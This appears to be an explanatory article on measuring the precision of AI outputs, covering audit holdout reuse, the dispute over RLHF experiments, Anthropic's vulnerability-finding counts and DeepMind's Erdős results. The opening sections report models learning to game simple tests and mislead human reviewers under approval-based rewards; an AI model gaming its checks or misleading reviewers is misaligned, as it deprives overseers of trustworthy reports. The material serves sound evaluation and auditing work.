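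The programming reward contained no human labels. Wen and colleagues had observed that people usually check programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model when its programs passed the two simplest tests available. The model learned to exploit a weakness that this reward shared with human reviewers. Withholding the audit labels therefore can't prevent a system from learning to exploit reviewers' weaknesses if its training reward has the same ones.

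### The dispute over the 2024 experiments

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found serious problems. In the reading task, the model that assigned rewards never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding convincing. The model answering the questions saw passages cut so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked enough information to determine the answer.

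They reran the reading experiment that used general chatbot preferences, this time with full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much, but not all, of the difference.

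Chandna and colleagues report that the original researchers defended the limited information as part of the design, because human evaluators often work under similar limits, but reply that the paper never mentions this choice. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming experiment, though they found that about a third of the experiment's problem descriptions had also been cut. A tight limit on program length may also have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read.

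The increases in the table are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads reviewers. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and their results help show when that incentive matters. A model gains most from sounding right when neither it nor the reward can determine which answer is right. When both had the passage, the model gained more by learning to answer correctly. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead of a stand-in for approval, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. Auditors should worry most about tasks where reviewers lack the time, material or skill to check an answer properly.

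### Checking the reviewers

To find out whether a system has fitted its reviewers' judgments, auditors need to check at least some of the items more thoroughly or in a different way. They might give experts a day instead of ten minutes, or the full source documents instead of a summary. For a program, they could run thousands of generated inputs instead of a few handwritten tests.

This check doesn't have to cover the whole sample. Suppose the usual reviewers pass 150 of 200 fresh items. Experts recheck a random 50 of the 150 and find 35 right, then recheck a random 20 of the 50 rejected items and find one right. The estimate for the pool is:

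0.75 × 35/50 + 0.25 × 1/20 = 53.8%

Using the reviewers' verdicts alone would have given a precision of 75%. The recheck also implies that reviewers pass about 49% of wrong items. If that share had been 30% in an earlier recheck, the system's mistakes would probably have become harder to spot. The precision estimate has a standard error of 5.4 points. With 70 expert labels alone it would be 6.0 points, so the reviewers' verdicts add little here.

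If developers reward the system for passing the stronger check, the system can learn that check's weaknesses too. Auditors should therefore keep labels from the stronger check out of training for longer than ordinary labels, and vary the checking method.

### How scores alone leak information

Developers who can request enough scores can fit a fixed set of items without seeing any labels. Suppose auditors hold 200 labelled items and will score any filter (a rule that accepts or rejects each item) by how often its decisions match the labels. A developer submits filters that decide by coin flip. Each should match about half the labels, but by chance some will score 53% and others 47%.

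A filter that scores 53% has guessed slightly more labels than it should, and reversing every decision of a filter that scores 47% gives the same small advantage. The developer reverses the low scorers and combines all the filters by majority vote. With k scores and n labels, the share of audit labels that the vote matches is about:

Φ(√(2k / (πn)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the chance that a standard normal draw falls below a given value.

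| Scores requested | Best single filter on the audit set | Majority vote on the audit set | Majority vote on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 57% | 61% | 50% |
| 100 | 59% | 71% | 50% |
| 400 | 60% | 87% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 96% | 50% |

The best single filter benefits only from the winner's curse, which grows slowly. The majority vote does much better because it uses information from every score. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse, meaning that what someone tests next depends on earlier results from the same data. A developer who keeps each edit that raises the score and discards the rest is doing something similar, though the edits aren't random. A confidence sequence doesn't help, because the developer changes the system after each result.

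Methods for preventing this have limits. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) explains that error bounds grow only logarithmically with the number of questions if analysts fix the questions in advance. If each question can depend on earlier answers, then under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no efficient method can keep its answers roughly valid for more than about n² questions, where n is the number of labels. For 200 labels, that theoretical ceiling is 40,000 questions, but the coin-flip developer does serious damage with 100.

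Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that ordinary analysis can go wrong in the same way. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes each and labelled them by coin flip, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They used half of the examples for training and kept the other half as a holdout set for checking the results. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both halves, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier that scored over 63% on the holdout. The analyst had used the holdout only to confirm individual attributes, which looks like good practice.

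### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose a procedure called Thresholdout, which stands between the developers and the holdout. Developers can do what they like with their own training data. When they ask for a score:

1. The program computes the score on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as four points, it returns the training score. The developers learn only that the holdout roughly agrees.
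3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold so developers can't locate it exactly. Because most answers reveal almost nothing about the holdout, developers can ask very many questions as long as few of them expose overfitting. On the coin-flip data, Thresholdout prevented the false result and reported an accuracy within about four points of the truth. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

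The method suits large test sets much better than small human audits. To guarantee answers within 10 points, with 95% confidence over 100 questions and a budget of one, the theorem requires a holdout of about 1.4 million items. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the theorem's settings for direct use, and their own experiment used much looser ones with 10,000 items. But an audit score based on 200 random labels has a standard error of 3.5 points. Even with no overfitting, the score would differ from the true value by more than four points about 26% of the time, so chance alone would soon use up the budget.

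### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses a narrower problem, in which participants in a competition submit repeatedly to climb a public leaderboard. The organisers need an accurate score only for the best submission so far. According to the explainer *the ladder mechanism for ml competitions*, the Ladder displays a new score only if it improves on the previous best by more than a set step.

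Suppose the step is three points and the displayed score is 54%. If the next four versions score 55%, 53%, 58% and 60%, the Ladder displays 54%, 54%, 58% and 58%. The coin-flip developer would learn very little, because the Ladder would display the same number for most of the filters whether they had scored 47% or 53%. Blum and Hardt report that the method withstood practical attacks and remained useful on real submissions to a Kaggle competition.

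That protection takes more labels. The Ladder's error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/3), where n is the number of labels, so halving the bound takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times for a sample that auditors use only once. Hardt later added randomness to the method and improved the rate to 1/n^0.4, so halving the bound takes less than six times as many.

Participants can also weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts, because each account gets its own answers. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that, in yes-or-no prediction contests, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company that audits its own system should therefore count scores by project, not by employee or automated agent.

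### A test of a sealed audit

*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) tests several ways of releasing audit scores under a deliberate attack. The audit was a fixed panel of examples, and the attacking program received only the scores. It proposed a change to a model, then used the resulting score to choose the next change. The main test had 200 examples and allowed 8,000 queries.

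They measured improvement as a fall in log loss, which is higher when a model gives the right answer a lower probability. The overfit gap is the improvement on the reused panel minus the improvement on fresh data. Their threshold allows for the panel being unrepresentative. If the panel's loss is within Δ of the true loss for every model considered, the measured improvement can be off by at most 2Δ, because it is the difference between a starting loss and a final one. In this test 2Δ was 1.64.

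| How the auditors release scores | Overfit gap | Runs above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score on the same panel every time | 3.24 | 20 of 20 |
| Score on a fresh subsample | 1.37 | 0 of 20 |
| Ladder | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| Rounded score | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| One score only | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |

Fresh subsampling passed, but its gap was 84% of the threshold, presumably because the subsamples came from the same panel. Drawing a new random sample from the pool would avoid reusing the panel. The attack failed against the three rules with gaps of zero, but this doesn't show how well those rules would reveal real progress, since a rule that released no scores would also have a gap of zero.

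The attack depended on a small panel. It crossed the threshold in every run with 800 or fewer examples and in none with 3,200 or more. It also stayed below the threshold in a full-scale test, where the panel was large relative to the number of queries. Most human audits have only a few hundred labels, which is small enough to be vulnerable. A person is unlikely to request 8,000 scores, but a program that searches for better prompts could easily do so.

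The damage was more obvious when Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on a panel of 24 examples. Its log loss on the panel improved by 2.39, but its loss on fresh data got worse by 1.50.

Auditors should report losses as well as gains. In one case, a model alternated between a better and a worse state. Counting only the gains gave a total improvement of 1.42, although the model had become slightly worse overall. Similarly, a company whose audited precision alternates between 54% and 57% could report a three-point gain every other month without any lasting improvement.

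### A working arrangement

For a monthly audit of a few hundred items, auditors can avoid most of these problems with ordinary record keeping:

1. Give custody of the labels to people who don't build the system, and store them where its training programs can't read them. Keep the identities of the sampled items secret too, because staff who know them can repair those items alone.
2. Draw a separate random development set. Developers can read it, train on it and test against it as often as they like.
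3. Have the developers freeze a version before the auditors draw the sample. Draw a new sample every round, leaving out any item that developers have already seen labels for and reporting how many that excludes.
4. Release one score per round, rounded to the nearest five points, after the developers have committed to a version.
5. Log everyone who sees a label or a score, with the date and the system version. Count every score released, including informal ones.
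6. Once the auditors have published a round's result, retire its labels into the development set. Never use them to measure a later version.

Rounding loses little information. With 200 labels from the invented pool, the standard error is 3.5 points, and rounding to the nearest five points raises it to about 3.8. Auditors can publish the exact figure and its interval when they retire the labels. If someone needs to know sooner whether the system is safe to use, the auditors can tell that person without telling the developers.

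Separating the development set from a sealed audit set follows the scientific practice of separating exploration from confirmation. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a scientist who forms hypotheses on one dataset and tests them on a separate holdout set before publishing.

A log shows when a result needs qualifying, though it can't prevent leaks. Readers can accept the published interval as stated if the log lists one score for the September sample, but they should discount the figure or ask for a new sample if it lists 40.

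### When labels seem too costly to withhold

Developers may object that expert labels take too much work to leave out of training and tuning. If checking one reported software fault takes an hour, 200 labels take 200 hours of skilled work, and they may reveal the most informative mistakes the developers will ever see.

Retirement addresses much of this, because it only delays the labels. At 200 labels a month, developers will have 2,200 of the year's 2,400 labels during the twelfth audit and will get the rest when its result appears. But if the system changes quickly, month-old labels describe mistakes that it no longer makes. Auditors should report a dangerous fault at once, keep the item's original label in that round's result, and record the disclosure in the log.

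Moving retired audit batches into training can also make it easier for the system to fit its outputs to the reviewers' preferences, because each batch adds examples of what they approve. Having experts correct a batch before it enters training reduces this risk but costs more.

Cross-fitting avoids the delay by using every label for both tuning and scoring. Developers divide 200 labels into five groups of 40, tune a version on four groups and score it on the fifth, which played no part in tuning that version. They repeat this until each group has been the test group once, then average the five scores.

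The developers must run the tuning five times, and the average describes versions tuned on 160 labels, not the final version tuned on all 200. The five versions also share most of their tuning labels, which makes an interval harder to calculate. Every tuning step, including any choice of features or prompts, has to stay inside the split. Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validation, a similar rotation, would not have helped their coin-flip analyst if the final classifier still used the same data for training and checking. Cross-fitting works best for automatic tuning, because a developer who reads the errors in one group can't forget them when working on the next.

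Even with repeated splitting, the guarantees that Zhang and colleagues give for SIREN hold only if the prompt search is finished and its shortlist is fixed. They no longer apply if developers look at the result, search again and reuse the same items.

The objection is strongest when labels are very scarce. A team that can collect only 60 labels would learn little from a sealed audit of 20 and may do better to cross-fit all 60, provided it describes the result as a development estimate. The objection is much weaker for a team that collects several hundred labels a month, because it loses only one month's use of the latest batch.

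## Judge a published precision figure: software vulnerabilities found by AI

Anthropic uses its Claude models, including Mythos Preview, to search open-source software for security flaws. It passes some findings to six outside security firms, which try to reproduce each flaw, decide whether it is real and rate its severity. The firms then write a report for the maintainers, the people who look after the software. Anthropic also sends some findings to maintainers without this check, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

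Anthropic publishes a count for each stage. The May figures below come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026).

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
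| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The 94.2% figure covers about a sixth of the candidates. It also leaves out the 63% of reports sent to maintainers that skipped outside review, which Anthropic warns may contain false positives.

### Bounds without assumptions

As with the invented system, the widest possible range for pool precision comes from counting every unreviewed candidate first as wrong and then as right. Choi and colleagues call the two ends identification bounds, to distinguish them from confidence intervals. In November, 31,590 candidates had no outside review, so the bounds are:

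lower bound = 6,009 / 37,966 = 15.8%

upper bound = (6,009 + 31,590) / 37,966 = 99.0%

Neither extreme is plausible, but the counts alone can't rule them out. Less extreme assumptions also give very different results:

| Share of unreviewed candidates that are valid | Pool precision | Valid candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 94.2% | 94.2% | about 35,800 |
| 80% | 82.4% | about 31,300 |
| 50% | 57.4% | about 21,800 |
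| 20% | 32.5% | about 12,300 |

The distance between the bounds equals the share of candidates left unreviewed, or 83 points. To narrow it to 10 points, the firms would have to review 90% of the candidates, more than 34,000 findings. A random sample of 385 candidates would give a 95% confidence interval at most 10 points wide.

If the firms had drawn their 6,376 findings at random, the 95% Wilson interval for all 37,966 candidates would be 93.6% to 94.8%. Hoeffding's inequality, a more cautious method that Choi and colleagues use because it holds whatever the true precision is, would still give a margin of only ±1.7 points.

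If the reviewed findings were not drawn at random, the same narrow interval applies only to those findings, or at most to future findings that Anthropic chooses in the same way.

### How Anthropic chose findings for review

Anthropic says it prioritises critical- and high-severity vulnerabilities. It doesn't describe a random draw or explain how it chooses among findings of the same severity.

The May figures show how strong this priority was. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of the 23,019 candidates high or critical, or 27%. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those, which is about 92% of all the findings they had reviewed. They had therefore reached 28% of the candidates that the model rated severe, but fewer than 1% of the others. (These shares are approximate because Anthropic reviewed a few of the 1,752 itself.)

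Help Net Security reports a criticism from Echo, a software supply chain company, that the reviewed findings were unlikely to be a random draw, so the rate may describe only the best candidates. The draw was almost certainly not random, but it is harder to establish that the rate describes only the best candidates. By the covariance formula, favouring severe findings raises the rate only if they are valid more often than the rest. In May, reviewers confirmed 90.6% of the findings that the model had rated severe. Subtracting the severe findings from the totals leaves about 148 reviewed findings with lower ratings, of which about 139, or 94%, were valid. Prioritising severe findings may therefore not have raised the rate at all, although those 148 weren't necessarily typical of the 16,817 candidates with lower ratings.

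How candidates were chosen within each severity level could matter more. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis Claude produced before any triage. A reproducible crash is more likely to be real than a hypothesis from reading the code. If the firms received mostly crashes, precision in the rest of the pool could be much lower than 94.2%, but the published counts don't separate crashes from hypotheses.

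For the same reason, the rise from 90.8% to 94.2% isn't clear evidence that the models improved. Between May and November, the firms reviewed another 4,476 findings and confirmed 95.7% of them. Better models could explain the higher rate, but so could a change in which findings Anthropic sent.

Anthropic has a good reason not to review at random, because it aims to get dangerous flaws fixed and skilled reviewers are scarce. Going by the May figures, 73% of the reviews in a random sample would have gone to findings that the model rated medium or low. Maintainers are also short of time, and Anthropic says some have asked it to slow down its reports. Anthropic also publishes the count at each stage, so readers can calculate the bounds, which they could not do from the 94.2% alone.

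Anthropic could keep its priorities and still measure the pool's precision by having the firms also review a random 200 of the 31,590 unreviewed candidates. This would add about 3% to the reviews they have already done. The standard error of the precision estimate for the unreviewed candidates would be at most 3.5 percentage points. Those candidates make up 83% of the pool, so the margin of error for the whole pool would be at most about six points either way.

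### The projection of nearly 3,900 severe flaws

Of the 1,752 severe-rated findings that reviewers had checked by May, 1,587 were valid and 1,094 (62.4%) were valid and also high or critical in the reviewers' judgement. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 findings that the model had rated severe:

6,202 × 1,094 / 1,752 = 3,873

It reported that Mythos Preview was on track to surface nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities if the rates so far held. If reviewers started with the most convincing reports, the remaining 4,450 will contain fewer severe flaws than the projection assumes. If we assume nothing about those reports, the total could be anywhere from 1,094 to 5,544. A random sample as large as the reviewed set would have given a range of about 3,750 to 4,000.

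The projection could also be too low, because it leaves out severe flaws that the model rated medium or low. In a later comparison of 1,868 findings, the model had rated 438 medium or low, and the firms rated 38 of those high or critical.

### Maintainers rate fewer flaws as severe

The number of severe flaws also depends on who rates them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings in Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a public list of findings the company has reported or plans to report. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that severely.

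Help Net Security reports similar results for 27 published vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview had rated eight of them critical, but only one was still critical after independent assessors and maintainers scored them. One of the seven downgraded vulnerabilities was in Temporal Server, a program for coordinating tasks across computers. According to the model, an attacker could control other users' tasks, but the maintainers scored the flaw 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. A model may be unable to determine from source code who holds such credentials.

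The security firms agree with Claude much more often. Anthropic reports that the firms chose the same severity level as Claude for 88.0% of the 1,868 findings compared. Claude rated 76.6% of these findings high or critical, and the firms rated 75.5% high or critical.

This comparison probably overstates the agreement because it includes only findings from the ledger. If Anthropic reports severe flaws first, a finding that a firm has downgraded is less likely to appear there. The firms agreed that 96% of the ledger findings Claude had rated severe were severe, while in May reviewers had agreed for only 69% of the valid findings with that rating. Claude's ratings may also have improved since then, and seeing Claude's rating before choosing their own, if the firms can do so, could raise agreement too.

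The maintainers' ratings are similarly limited because they cover only the findings that maintainers chose to rate, typically in a published advisory, so the 51.3% may not hold for the other findings. But maintainers know how people use their software, and their ratings are a good reason to treat the 3,900 as an estimate by the firms' standards rather than the maintainers'.

### What counts as a true positive

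Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if a security firm confirmed it, even if someone had already reported the same flaw. The count also includes "won't fix" findings, which are real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to address, perhaps because the faulty code rarely runs. Anthropic says it learns maintainers' views only after they have assessed a report. It calls the number of true positives only one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable, though slower to appear.

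The 94.2% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often the firms found something real, but not of how often a maintainer would find something worth fixing. Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported findings by November, but that figure can't yet be used to estimate how many were worth fixing, because maintainers had had little time to deal with the most recent ones.

Garrity questions the true positive rate, which was 91.4% at the time, partly because the ledger contained 247 withdrawn or duplicate findings and only 202 fixed ones. This is weak evidence of false positives, because Anthropic says it also withdraws an entry when the flaw was already known or when an edit gives the entry a new identifying code. But duplicates do affect the counts. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals, mainly because many of the findings it had reported duplicated its other findings. It did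 not lower the candidate total, so the 37,966 candidates may still include some flaws more than once.

### One project's own verdicts

The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, has published its own verdicts on Claude's findings. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes two scans on his blog.

In May, someone with access to Mythos Preview sent Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), the curl team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and judged three to be false positives and one to be an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that were not presented as vulnerabilities, and barely any of those were false positives.

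In November, a free-standing Anthropic service called OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of them rated low. daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Precision is 11% if only vulnerabilities count as correct, and 91% if any real problem counts. Applying the suggested fix for the completely wrong finding would have introduced the vulnerability the finding described. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but classified bugs as vulnerabilities much too readily.

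The 94.2% figure has the same ambiguity. Anthropic says in one place that the firms assess whether a finding is a "real bug" and in another that the rate reflects how often they found a "real vulnerability". For curl, the rate changes by 80 percentage points depending on which of the two is counted.

Curl is an unusual project. Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes there before the May scan, so fewer easy flaws remained. The team had also recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so the same 45 reports might have scored higher a year earlier.

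Other users have had different results. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, saw a false positive rate of about 30% across its products when using models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The rate fell as the company gave the models more information about its software. These figures show how much precision varies with the software and the reviewers, but none of them can replace a random sample of Anthropic's candidates.

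### When experts grade everything the system passes

Google DeepMind took a different approach when it screened 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all listed as open in an online database. Its AI agent, Aletheia, proposes a solution, checks it with a verifier that is also a language model, and revises it until the verifier approves or the attempts run out. Human experts then graded the solutions that had passed. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, give the count at each stage:

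| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions passed by the AI verifier | 212 |
| Solutions that experts could grade | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Meaningfully correct | 13 |

A solution is technically correct if it is valid under some reading of the problem, and meaningfully correct if it answers the question Erdős intended. The verifier had approved every solution, but audited promoted precision is 31.5% if all technically correct solutions count and 6.5% if only meaningfully correct ones do.

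These figures have no sampling error, because the experts graded every solution they could. The only gap is the 12 they couldn't grade. The strict figure for all 212 solutions is between 6.1% and 11.8%, depending on how many of those 12 are right. That range is far narrower than the one for Anthropic's candidates. Grading everything was feasible because the verifier had passed only 212 solutions.

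Aletheia did much better on easier material. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested it on PhD-level exercises. It answered fewer than 60% of them, and more than 82% of those answers were right. The two tests used somewhat different versions of the underlying model, but one would expect precision to drop when a verifier that makes mistakes screens a pool with few right answers.

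Feng and colleagues classify five of the 13 successes as seemingly new solutions and eight as solutions that already existed in the literature. Their later paper counts only four open questions as resolved. It excludes one problem with a correct proof because the result wasn't new: the problem turned out to be nearly identical to a question on a 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team.

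Dividing 13 by 700 gives 1.9%, but Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) caution in *From Solvers to Research* that this isn't a rate of successful proofs. The figure combines new proofs with solutions found in the literature. The experts also graded only solutions the verifier had passed, so the screening can't show how many correct solutions the verifier rejected.

### What a report should state

Jiang and colleagues propose a reporting checklist for mathematical claims, which also covers originality, computing resources and human help. For a precision figure, readers need eight things:

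1. **Pool size.** Give the number of outputs the system produced and the dates they cover. Say whether the number counts reports or distinct faults.
2. **Promotion rule.** Explain which score, check or person decided what the system put forward, and give the threshold.
3. **Choice of reviewed items.** If reviewers drew them at random, give the inclusion probabilities. If they didn't, describe the priorities they followed, including how they chose among items with the same priority.
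4. **Labellers.** Say who judged the items, whether they work for the developer, and whether they could see the system's verdicts or ratings.
5. **Meaning of "right".** Say how the figure treats duplicates, partly correct items and real problems that nobody will fix. If a stricter definition would change the result, give both figures.
6. **Counts.** Give the number of items at every stage, including those the reviewers couldn't judge.
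7. **Interval.** Give a confidence interval and name the population it covers. If reviewers didn't choose the items at random, give the no-assumption bounds for the pool as well.
8. **Past uses of the labels.** Say whether developers had already used them to train the system, tune it or choose a version, and how many earlier scores they had seen.
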